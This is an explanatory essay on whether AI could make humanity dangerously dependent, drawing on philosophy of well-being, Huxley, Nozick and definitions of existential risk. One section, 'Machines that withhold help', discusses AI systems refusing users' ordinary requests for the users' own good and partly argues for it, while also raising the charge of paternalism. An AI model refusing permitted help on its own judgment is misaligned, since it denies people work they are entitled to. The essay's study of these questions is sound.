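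In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how various AI catastrophes might come about, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegating decisions becomes an existential problem only if people permanently lose the means of revising that delegation. They point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority, and they do not think people have to supervise every action or understand every part of a system. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss therefore has to explain why people could never regain the means of revision.

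For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. The residents in the water example might go thirty years without influencing a single decision, but they could recover their influence fairly quickly if the contract for the AI system expired every five years and other suppliers were available. A city whose residents still debated every decision might be in more danger if it could never leave its contract.

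This is a better test than Krook's analogy because it separates a convenient arrangement from a trap. It is also demanding, because the means of revision must work in practice as well as on paper. The alert country fails, and the idle country seems to pass, but nobody has used most of the idle country's powers for years, so it is hard to tell whether they still work. Hospitals regularly start their backup generators for a similar reason. A society could test its powers by changing a system's supplier, overruling one of the system's decisions to see whether it complies, or running a department without the system for a week.

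These exercises would need people who could judge the results, and voters who cared enough to insist on the exercises. The idle country would have trouble finding either. It would also be tempted to cancel the exercises, because they would interrupt a good service and nearly always reveal no problems.

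## Is a comfortable life without agency a worse life?

Suppose AI runs a city so well that nobody has to decide anything that matters. The water is clean, nobody is poor or ill, and the residents say they are content and mean it. The last premise of the enfeeblement argument is that a future like this would be far worse than others we could have had. Whether that is true depends largely on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. Well-being differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good without being good for the donor.

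### Three theories of well-being

Ana was born in this city. An AI system chose her flat, plans her meals and arranges evenings with friends she enjoys seeing. She swims and watches films, and the hardest decision she has ever made is which beach to go to.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, which imply different verdicts on Ana.

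According to hedonism, her life is going very well. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and she has plenty of both. Agency would help her only if it brought her more pleasure. In a standard objection, you choose between eighty years as a human and a life of any length as an oyster that feels a very faint pleasure. If the oyster feels a thousandth as much pleasure each year, its total pleasure exceeds the human's after 80,000 years. Many people would still choose to be human, though some would choose the oyster. A machine-run future could also be mildly pleasant and extremely long, and by Bentham's measure its length could make it better than a shorter, more eventful one.

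John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are better in kind, and that people who have known both kinds can tell which are better. Nobody in Ana's city has known both. Mill thought the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily if people don't use it, so he would not have trusted her neighbours' opinion. But critics have long objected that if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, something besides pleasure matters.

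According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Ana wants little and gets all of it, so by the simplest version her life also goes well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this version by imagining an offer to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure, with a free dose every morning for life. You would wake each day with a strong desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction improves your life, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit suggested giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. By that standard, a woman who wants to stay capable would be worse off if she became like Ana. It is harder to explain why Ana herself is worse off, because she has never wanted any other life.

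According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, often including friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. Ana has friends but has achieved almost nothing, so on this view her life lacks something important even though she doesn't miss it. Her life might still be better overall than that of an exhausted nurse who makes difficult decisions all day, if Ana lives to 150 in perfect health and the list includes health and friendship. Sceptics also ask how autonomy can be good for Ana if it wouldn't attract her even once she fully understood it.

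If people really are content, the premise about value holds only if agency matters in itself or protects something else that does. A hedonist can accept that agency matters as a safeguard. Suppose Ana's city gives each person 10 units of pleasure a year and a more strenuous society gives 8. If the city has a 1 per cent chance each year of a breakdown that nobody can repair, it will last 100 years on average and produce 1,000 units per place in its population. If the strenuous society can repair most faults and its yearly risk is only 0.1 per cent, it will last 1,000 years on average and produce 8,000. But people with strong aims also start wars, and if that gave the strenuous society the higher risk, Ana's city would produce more pleasure.

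Russell appears to think that freedom matters in itself. When 80,000 Hours asked him about building conscious machines that would be delighted to serve people, he objected that nobody would want to drug humans into being happy servants without freedom. The example is persuasive, but those servants are also being exploited, whereas the machines serve Ana.

### The Controller and the Savage

The best-known argument about a comfortable life without agency is in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). John, known as the Savage, grew up outside the World State reading Shakespeare. He argues with Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who run the world. Mond says that people are happy because they get what they want and never want what they can't get, and if anything goes wrong, they take a drug called soma. The Controllers have given up great art, free science and religion for this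 stability. The Savage says he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom. When Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, as well as the rights to grow old, catch typhoid, go hungry and live in fear, the Savage says he claims them all.

In Brave New World, Mond cites two experiments as evidence. The Controllers settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, the cleverest caste, and let them govern themselves. Within six years they had a civil war that killed 19,000 of them, and the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. In Ireland, the Controllers cut the working day to four hours, which made people restless and led them to take more soma. Since then, the Controllers have left thousands of labour-saving inventions unused. Like many critics of comfort, Mond thinks most people cope badly with leisure, so he makes them work.

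These experiments are fictional, so they can only show what Mond's argument depends on. He defends the World State by its consequences and would presumably have to change his mind if free people turned out to be happier. The Savage thinks some things are worth having however unhappy they make us. But both assume that freedom comes with typhoid, and a capable AI could presumably cure typhoid and leave people free. Huxley came to regret giving the Savage only two options, and wrote in a 1946 foreword that he would now add a third, a community of free and sane people living outside the World State.

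The novel is also a poor test of comfort on its own, because so much else is wrong with the World State. Technicians stunt embryos to produce the lower castes, loudspeakers play slogans to sleeping children, and nobody has parents or a lasting love. Many readers who are horrified by the World State might be much less horrified by Ana's city.

Mond may come closest in the book to being one of Mill's competent judges. He was a gifted physicist and has read the banned books. His superiors let him choose between exile on an island, where he could have continued his research, and training as a Controller, and he chose the training. His choice is weak evidence that the contented life is better, because becoming a Controller gave him more power to decide things than almost anyone alive. He also tells one of the men he is exiling that he almost envies him.

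### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing it isn't real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, which would suggest that they care about more than how their lives feel. For decades philosophers treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the most convincing form of the argument infers that so many people value reality because it really is valuable. That inference is much weaker if something else explains people's answers.

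In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether people's answers about the experience machine showed status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. He asked people to imagine learning that they were already in the machine, then asked whether they would want to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes his three versions of the question, which differed in what people knew about their life outside. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy inside or outside the machine.

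| Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay in real life | 84% |
| Leave the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 54% |
| Leave the machine to be a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Leave the machine for a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Choose for Boris, who would enjoy the machine far more | 45% |
| Choose for Boris, who would be equally happy in either | 90% |

When people knew nothing about life outside De Brigard's machine, 46 per cent chose to stay in it and 54 per cent chose to leave. About 84 per cent should have stayed if they cared only about staying where they were, and about 84 per cent should have left if they cared only about reality. The comparison is rough, because different students answered different questions and the 13 per cent was only three people out of 24, but it suggests that status quo bias explains only part of the usual answer. De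 Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may also be averse to risk. Loyalty may be another factor, because someone who leaves the machine leaves behind everyone she knows. Weijers mentions experiments by a critic, Basil Smith, which suggest that this loyalty made the bias look larger than it is.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that Boris's two lives were equally good. Rowland reasonably replies that people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. The freebie problem is more serious. Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that reality matters should choose it. The result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. When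 Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable, a small majority chose the machine.

None of these studies is directly about Ana. Nozick's user loses contact with the world and also stops doing anything in it, since she only seems to write the novel. Ana's friends and beaches are real, so the usual reason for refusing the machine, losing contact with reality, doesn't apply to her. In one experiment, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, and the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. On the other hand, Nozick tempted his readers mostly with experiences of succeeding at something difficult, so he evidently thought these would appeal to them more than a lifetime of being waited on.

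A better test for agency would describe two equally happy sisters who live among the same people, one who plans her own life and one whose life is planned by an AI. To avoid the freebie problem, researchers could make the second sister happier by different amounts and see when people switched to judging her life better. They would also need to keep people's admiration for the first sister from influencing that judgment. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a similar objection to comparisons like Rowland's, where the real life may seem better because it does more for other people.

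Status quo bias could also affect judgements about the whole enfeeblement argument. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) found evidence in four studies with 2,454 people that this bias influences how people evaluate new technology. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for it. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for people to have less to decide should ask whether it would be good for them to have more, for instance by choosing their own medical treatment without a doctor. Most people would say no, so they need to explain why the present amount is about right. One possible answer is that decisions differ in value, since a person gives up far more agency by handing over the choice of whom to live with than by handing over the laundry.

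### Wanting only what one has

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by ceasing to want what they cannot have. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only about 2.5 per cent of the widows did. The widows were probably no healthier, but they had learned to expect very little.

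Ana's contentment might be of this kind. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, discusses Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt", in which an automated house does everything for a family. The father removes a machine that paints pictures because he wants his son to learn to paint. The boy complains that he only wants to look, listen and smell, and asks what else there is to do.

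But the boy could have painted if he had wanted to, while the widows could not have got good medical care just by wanting it. Ana's lack of interest in running the city is suspicious if the AI would refuse to let her take part, because she may, like the fox, have stopped wanting what she couldn't have. That suspicion doesn't apply if the AI would let her and she would rather swim.

Preferences also adapt in ways that nobody objects to. A man of fifty who no longer wants to be a ballet dancer has come to terms with his age, and he is better off for it. Admiration for effort may itself be adaptive, because for nearly all of history people had to work, and work was easier to bear if they thought it was noble. It would be unfair to dismiss Ana's love of ease as adaptive and keep our own respect for hard work. A fairer test would be for some of her neighbours to swap places for a few years with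 people from a place where people still ran things. If most of her neighbours asked to stay away for good, their earlier contentment would look much more like sour grapes.

An AI system could also change what people want. 80,000 Hours introduces Russell's views with the example of video recommenders, which can increase viewing time by shifting people's opinions until they are easier to predict. A system that tries to satisfy people's desires could similarly make those desires easier to satisfy, as the person who supplied Parfit's drug did.

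### From agents to patients

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* that automation will make people less like moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, and more like moral patients, who can be helped or harmed but do not set moral goals of their own. He doesn't claim that people will lose the status of agents. He thinks of agency as something like a muscle, which weakens when people have little need or desire to use it.

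Danaher describes three trends that together could remove most outlets for human agency. Machines take people's jobs, algorithms take over public decisions, and AI personal assistants take over private ones. Losing only one outlet would not matter much, because people could put their effort into another. A welfare officer might still sign the letter that stops someone's benefits, but if she cannot understand or question the algorithm's recommendation, she does little more than approve it. Danaher admits that paid work makes many people miserable, but he is also wary of a basic income, because people would receive the money as a benefit and not for something they had produced.

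Danaher's argument that this would be bad rests on how much modern societies value agency. Ancient ethics praised active virtues such as courage, liberal states protect people's freedom because they regard them as agents, and much moral progress has consisted in recognising the agency of slaves and women. This shows that agency matters a great deal to us, but not that Ana is worse off without it. A society without property would have little use for laws against theft, and that alone would not make it a bad society. To convince a contented population that it is worse off, Danaher needs a reason that doesn't depend on what his own civilisation already values.

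In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan makes the more practical objection that, even if the temptation to rely on AI exists, Danaher has not shown that most people would give in to it. Many people say they would refuse Nozick's machine, whatever pleasure it offered, because they want to live their own lives. Chan thinks they might, for the same reason, refuse an assistant that ran their lives, though he accepts that they might give in once offered one.

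This is a fair demand for evidence, but the machine is a misleading guide to what people would do, because entering it is one enormous decision that nobody could overlook. People hand decisions to an assistant gradually, first letting it book a table and later letting it run their diary. Recent work also disputes the older finding that people by default avoid letting algorithms make decisions, as *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes.

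### A life of games

Danaher became more hopeful. In his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he defended a future in which people leave the necessary work to machines and devote themselves to games and virtual worlds, where they can still set goals, cooperate and improve.

Bernard Suits made the classic case for this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball to go into the hole, but she doesn't carry it there, because then she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits imagines a utopia in which machines produce anything people wish for, nobody has psychological troubles, and every scientific question has an answer on file. A man called John Striver is bored there and takes up carpentry. He could have a house at once, but he chooses to build one by hand for the challenge, so he is playing a game by Suits's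 definition. Suits thought that anything people still found worth doing in utopia would be a game.

If agency is valuable in itself, games preserve a good deal of it. A chess player forms plans, judges positions and lives with her mistakes. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that difficulty makes an achievement valuable, so climbing a mountain is worth something even if a helicopter could take you to the top. But most people would think it better to find a vaccine than to solve an equally hard puzzle, and in utopia there would be only puzzles left to solve. Suits recognized this problem. His Grasshopper has a vision in which people decide that life isn't worth living if they are only playing, so they persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that scientists need to solve the old problems again.

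Games are much less useful as a safeguard, because skill at chess doesn't help people repair power stations. But a country could choose some games for the practical skills they preserve. If towns competed every summer to run part of the electricity grid by hand, the sport would have real stakes and the winners would be useful in an emergency.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where purpose is even harder to find. Striver's carpentry at least keeps him fit. In Bostrom's "solved world", a drug could do that, a machine could put a new skill directly into his brain, and a robot might raise his children better than he could. People would never need to make an effort as a means to something else, including their own improvement. Bostrom argues that they could still have pleasure, rich experiences, absorbing activities and purposes they set themselves. Some purposes also depend on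 who carries them out, such as drawing a card for a grandmother who wants one made by you, even if a machine could make a more beautiful one.

But the card matters only because your grandmother wants it and you would hate to disappoint her. In a world where people could edit their desires, either of you could remove the wish, and in Ana's city it might fade on its own. Bostrom gives a good answer to people who want to act but see no point in it, though he offers less to people who no longer want to act.

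### Losing the capacity to care

Rousse is concerned with the person who lives comfortably but without agency. He calls the danger "existential", though he does not mean human extinction. He argues that people form their values by practising the skills of caring, which include putting a vague concern into words, so there is no ready-made set of human values for an AI to learn and satisfy. One of his examples is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise a common form of mistreatment and organise against it. If an AI assistant had written each woman's complaint for her, it might have dealt with the complaint politely and left her with no reason to look for the words.

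This helps explain why satisfied desires may be poor evidence of a good life. Ana has no frustrated ambitions, but in Rousse's view that may be because she has had little chance to form ambitions. He adds that caring is never finished, since a person who cares about a friend or a garden can always do more for them.

Care is not always good, however. Rousse says that it is morally neutral, and that members of a drug cartel care about their operation just as doctors in a medical charity care about theirs. If people cared less, there might be fewer cartels, feuds and holy wars. He replies that ethical care also requires accountability, respect for autonomy and freedom from domination. But then care alone doesn't tell us which lives are good, and a hedonist can ask why Ana should want more of it. Perhaps the best reply is that care is valuable as a safeguard, because somebody who cared about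 nothing would not object if her city began to treat people badly.

Machines that seem to care might reduce people's wish to care for one another. Thompson quotes an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV warns that imitated care may gradually take away the desire for real human relationships. The risk seems greatest for lonely people, who also have the most to gain from a machine's company.

### Machines that withhold help

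If these losses are real, a good AI might sometimes decline to help, like Russell's machine that leaves people to tie their own shoelaces. Russell thinks this would be consistent with what people want, because in his proposal a machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, and one of those preferences is to avoid becoming enfeebled.

Christian compares such an AI to someone who looks after a child or an old person. A good carer accepts people as they are but also prepares them, where possible, to manage without her, and sometimes she has to say no. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL frightens viewers by refusing to open a door, but Christian points out that agreeing can be frightening too. The automated nursery in "The Veldt" gives the children whatever they want, so it turns their violent thoughts into a landscape of feeding lions.

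He suggests four possible grounds on which an AI might refuse to place a bet for a compulsive gambler. The first is that its makers or the rest of society object, as when chatbots refuse to help build bombs. The second is that the man will be grateful next year. The third is that he also wants to keep his house, and that this is the higher of his two aims. The fourth is that gambling is bad for him whatever he wants. The second and third grounds fit a desire theory of well-being, while the fourth needs something closer to an objective list theory.

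Rousse borrows a phrase from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and says that a carer should help people with what they "want to want". The man with the unplayed guitar wants to watch the next episode, but he may also want to be someone who would rather practise. An AI system could easily miss that second desire. Some systems infer people's goals from what they do, and this man mostly watches television. Others learn from the answers people prefer, and few people prefer being told to do something themselves. Companies could instead ask him the next morning whether he was glad he had watched. A movement called Time Well Spent urged social media companies to do something like this in 2016.

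An AI that refuses to help people in order to protect their agency can be accused of paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good against their will. Parents may make a child tie her own shoelaces because she cannot yet judge what she will need and because they will not always be there. These reasons may not apply to an adult using AI, since she can usually judge for herself and the AI might always be there. If she has arthritis, refusing to tie her shoelaces is cruel. An AI that decides how much its users should do for themselves also takes over one of the most important decisions in their lives, so it could weaken the agency it is trying to protect.

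The charge is much weaker if the user asks for the refusal in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, a student could tell her assistant in January not to write any of her essays until June, and to wait a day before acting if she changed her mind. The assistant would then be enforcing her own decision. This helps people whose long-term wishes conflict with their impulses, but Ana has no such conflict and would never turn the setting on.

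Another reason to withhold help is to protect other people's interests. Courts make citizens sit on juries mainly because everyone needs juries, not because the experience is good for jurors, so jury duty isn't generally considered paternalistic. On the same grounds, a society that needs some people who can check its machines could require engineers to work without AI for a few weeks each year. This argument wouldn't justify a machine that refuses to tie anyone's shoelaces, because a society doesn't need everybody to have every skill.

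Russell's proposal also depends on people continuing to dislike enfeeblement. A machine that serves human preferences would push today's users to keep some of their abilities. But if their grandchildren preferred ease and did not wish they wanted anything else, nothing in the machine's design would lead it to refuse them. It could keep protecting them only if its designers gave it an objective standard of what is good for people, which would be hard to defend against the charge of paternalism.

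Even while people still object to enfeeblement, companies may not sell them machines that help prevent it, because machines that simply do what users ask would probably sell better. Christian notes that a company such as Netflix knows what people click on and how long they watch, but knows much less about whether a late night in front of the television was good for them. It can therefore test a more tempting product within days, but might need years to gather evidence that a demanding one left people better off.

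People pay for activities that take effort, such as language courses, climbing walls and gyms. But the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found in 2006 that gym members who paid more than $70 a month went only about four times a month. They paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. Many had probably expected to go more often. An AI company could similarly sell an assistant that makes its users do the work, and earn a good profit from people who soon switch that feature off but keep paying.

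## A catastrophe of its own, a risk factor, or a social problem

If every city in the world came to resemble Ana's, people would live comfortably without deciding anything important for as long as the machines kept running. Russell groups a future like this with nuclear war. Others worry more about what might happen to such people next, and some expect a loss that humanity would survive. They disagree partly about what will happen and partly about what "existential" means.

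### What makes a catastrophe existential

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. The second half of the definition covers futures in which nobody dies. One is "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation develops very advanced technology but does so "in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed" (Bostrom, quoted in Critch and Krueger). Ana's world would count if a life without agency is a dismal use of that technology. But Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, so her world might not count if the machines were conscious and led splendid lives.

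In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he thinks of as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Humanity could go extinct, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or civilisation could survive in a form with little or no value, which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia.

The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Dystopia* says Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people do. In an undesired dystopia nobody does, which can happen when each person makes a rational choice but everyone dislikes the combined result. Russell's students, who each sensibly decide not to study medicine, are heading for one of these. In a desired dystopia, most people want things to stay as they are. Enfeeblement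 could begin as an undesired dystopia and become a desired one, once the people who regretted the loss had died and their grandchildren saw nothing wrong. The entry notes that whether that world is a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. A hedonist might say it isn't.

The word "potential" causes a further difficulty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. The two give different answers for a society that could recover its agency but almost certainly won't. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and a contented, idle one is worth 5. If the chance of flourishing falls from 90 to 2 per cent, the best possible future is still worth 100, but the expected value falls from 90.5 to 6.9. Someone using the first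 definition could say that nothing final had happened, while someone using the second could say that humanity had lost more than nine-tenths of its expected value.

### Scope, severity and permanence

Together, the definitions provide three tests: how many people the loss affects, how bad it is, and whether it lasts. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it threatens about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential.

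Enfeeblement meets the test of scope only if it reaches nearly everyone. If people in Europe stopped running anything but people in Africa still built, governed and argued, humanity could still correct its course. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research group Forethought, argues against treating every future as either nearly worthless or nearly perfect, partly because different groups may divide the world's resources. If a third of those resources supported people who still had their own aims, the future would be much worse than it could have been, but far from worthless.

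How severe the harm is depends on what one compares the future with. In a chart that Grey and Segerie reproduce, Bostrom ranks harms as imperceptible, endurable or crushing, where a crushing harm kills people or drastically and permanently lowers their quality of life. Ana's life is long, healthy and pleasant, so compared with most people today she may have suffered no harm. But if the comparison is with what her civilisation might have achieved, the loss could be enormous. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions use the second comparison, so a world could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it were satisfied.

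Permanence is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can wait indefinitely to see whether people recover. The loss would meet Sienicki and Sienicki's test only if there were no realistic way to reverse it.

### Disaster or diminished life

Russell's comparison with nuclear war is persuasive about scope, and about severity if one shares his values, but less so about permanence. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild within a few centuries, and idle people with intact libraries and machines to help them might not need longer.

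Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, summarises a related worry that children who never expect to need a job may not become informed enough to work out what they want AI to do. Russell's own solution to the problem of control is to keep machines safe by having them learn what people want. Enfeeblement threatens this solution because people with only vague wishes would guide the machines poorly.

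The philosopher Nir Eisikovits describes a milder danger. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, he calls it existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He expects people to get worse at judgements, such as whom to hire, as they make fewer of them. Recommendation systems also leave less to chance, so people less often stumble on a place or person they come to love. Students who no longer write essays lose a way of learning to think critically. He thinks humanity will survive these losses but live a poorer life.

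In 2023, Eisikovits dismissed extinction scenarios partly because AI systems then performed specific tasks and could not make broad plans. That reason is now out of date, but his point about judgement does not depend on it. He doesn't explain why the losses would stay modest. If people make fewer judgements every decade, the diminished humanity he describes might eventually become Ana's world, and the other writers disagree about whether that would be apocalyptic.

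### How enfeeblement could make other disasters likelier

A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely without being one itself. War between great powers is a common example. It would probably not kill everyone, but it might lead a government to build or release something that would.

Critch and Krueger count enfeeblement among such conditions because weaker people and institutions would mismanage dangerous technology. The technology need not be AI, since a badly run laboratory can also lose track of a virus. They also describe how a safe AI system could become dangerous without changing. Its developers build it for a society that can supervise it and survive its mistakes, but the society then becomes less capable and can no longer handle it. Their example is a conflict that destroys resources or people's ability to coordinate, but a slow loss of skill could have the same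 effect.

Temporary weakness could therefore do permanent damage. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 0.1 per cent a year in a capable society and 0.3 per cent in an enfeebled one, the risk over a century would be about 10 per cent in the first and 26 per cent in the second. A hundred years of enfeeblement would add about 16 percentage points to the risk, even if everybody recovered afterwards.

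But a comfortable society might also be safer. Critch and Krueger point out that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other catastrophes. If machines spotted new diseases and guarded weapons better than capable people ever did, the yearly risk might fall to 0.05 per cent, or about 5 per cent over a century. Enfeeblement would then make disasters more likely only if skilled people would have added to the machines' protection. They probably would if most of the machines shared a design and were liable to make the same mistake, because only they could provide an independent check.

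Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts this accumulative hypothesis with the decisive hypothesis, in which a very advanced AI system causes an abrupt disaster. In the accumulative case, lesser disruptions weaken society for years until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger may be modest, just as the failure of one power station can black out a region if the rest of the grid is already overloaded.

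She illustrates this with an imaginary 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems. Enfeeblement would also fit on her list, though she does not include it, because a blackout lasts longer when nobody knows how to restart the grid.

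Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", but a gradual decline has no obvious decisive moment. The last day recovery was still possible could count as one, though people alive at the time would probably not notice it. In Forster's story, that day may have been when the last engineer who understood the whole Machine died.

Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends in collapse. She explains how accumulated weakness could destroy a civilisation, but not how one could stay comfortable and idle for ever, so her argument gives more support to treating enfeeblement as a risk factor than as a catastrophe in its own right. She also leaves locating the critical threshold to other work, so a government could not yet use her hypothesis to tell how close collapse was.

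### Disappointing futures

A future can also go wrong without a collapse or an obvious dystopia. Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, describes a world of about ten billion people who are all wealthy by today's standards and somewhat happier than we are, but who never settle another planet. Many people would be delighted with that future, but Dickens calls it disappointing because a civilisation that spread through the galaxy might contain something like a trillion times as many happy lives. His reasoning assumes that creating an extra happy person is good and that each one matters as much as the last. People who reject that assumption have much less reason to find this future disappointing.

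Dickens does not discuss enfeeblement, but his argument offers a way round the dispute about whether Ana's life is bad. A hedonist who thinks Ana is doing very well might still want a trillion more people like her, and her neighbours are unlikely to build the starships. (The machines could, if somebody had once asked them to.)

Dickens also gathers estimates of how likely the outcomes are, including some by Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher John Leslie, and adds a small survey of his own.

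| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction within five centuries | 30% or more |
| Bostrom, 2002 | An existential disaster | At least 25% |
| Ord, 2020 | Humanity never fulfils its potential | About 50% |
| Survey of 12 people, average | An existential catastrophe | 42% |
| Survey of 12 people, average | A disappointing future | 39% |
| Dickens | A "fast" existential catastrophe | 50% |

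The survey's respondents came from a Facebook group for effective altruists. On every question, their answers ranged from 0.1 per cent or less to 90 per cent or more, so the averages mean very little. None of the figures in the table is about enfeeblement, and there seems to be no published estimate of its probability. Any such estimate would be mostly a guess about whether people could recover.

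### Reasons to expect recovery

Recovery only has to start once. If each generation of comfortable people had a 5 per cent chance of beginning to take back control, the chance that none had done so would be about 18 per cent after a thousand years and less than 1 per cent after three thousand. Whether the loss is permanent therefore depends on whether recovery gets harder over time, and how quickly. If the chance of recovery started at 5 per cent and halved with each generation, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that people never recovered.

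People who wanted to relearn lost skills would have machines to teach them, unlike the Americans who had to rediscover how to make Fogbank. A city would have engineers again if a few hundred of its people studied for ten or fifteen years.

Breakdowns could also show people how dependent they had become. After a long power cut, people buy torches and ask who was responsible. But the shock has to be large enough to alarm people and small enough for them to survive. In Forster's story, Vashti got used to the sighs in her music, and by the time the beds failed to appear it was too late. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the shock causes an already weakened society to collapse. So breakdowns are most useful early, when some people still know what to do about them.

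Some groups never join in. The Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict modern technology, number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years, because their families are large and most of their children stay. Each congregation discusses which machines to allow. This is a good example of collective agency, and it has survived for generations next to an extremely comfortable society.

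If a group like this makes up 1 per cent of the population, it has one member for every 99 other people. If that ratio grows by 2 per cent a year, the group reaches half the population in about 232 years, because 1.02 to the power of 232 is about 99.

This assumes that the children stay. Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies the ratio by about 1.81 over a 30-year generation. If a fifth of each new generation left and had families of ordinary size, the group would need about 500 years to reach half, and its share would level off near 55 per cent. If more than about 22 per cent left, it would never reach half. The temptation to leave might also be much stronger in a world like Ana's than in Pennsylvania today.

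A large population alone does not bring power, either. A group with half the population could win elections, if elections still determined who governed, but others might own the machines and the land and control the police. The Amish would be well placed to survive if the machines stopped, but much less able to take over running them. Their children usually leave school at about 14, and their communities rely on outside hospitals.

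The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we have not met any aliens if intelligent life is common. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Miller (2006) suggests that they became addicted to computer games. Evolution gave us a desire for the signs of survival and reproduction, such as sweet food and friendly company, and technology can supply these signs with less effort than the real thing requires. For example, watching a sitcom about friends is easier than maintaining real friendships. Miller calls this the Great Temptation, and thinks most intelligent species die out gradually because they devote more resources to pleasure and fewer to their children.

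Some families resist, however, partly because they have inherited more self-control. Miller expects their descendants to outlast everyone else's, and he thinks these families are likely to be religious fundamentalists and opponents of consumerism.

The two parts of his argument don't fit together very well. If resisters usually won, they would have settled the galaxy and we might well have noticed them. His theory explains the silence only if resisters nearly always fail, and he does suggest that they may have inherited just "a few other planets". But intelligent life may simply be very rare, in which case the silence isn't evidence about whether comfort is dangerous.

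On Miller's account, a comfortable decline could also end in extinction. If women averaged 1.4 children each, every generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and eight billion people would become about 140 million in ten generations. A decline that continued to extinction would satisfy the first half of Bostrom's definition, whatever one thinks about the value of agency. The groups that abstain are the main reason to doubt that the decline would go that far.

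### Reasons to expect no recovery

Competition could keep people dependent even if they wanted their skills back. A country that switched off its automated factories for a year, so that people could learn to run them, would fall behind its rivals. Competition is therefore a serious obstacle to giving up the machines, but a much smaller one to training a few thousand engineers while the machines keep running. The obstacle might also disappear if competition between countries ever ended.

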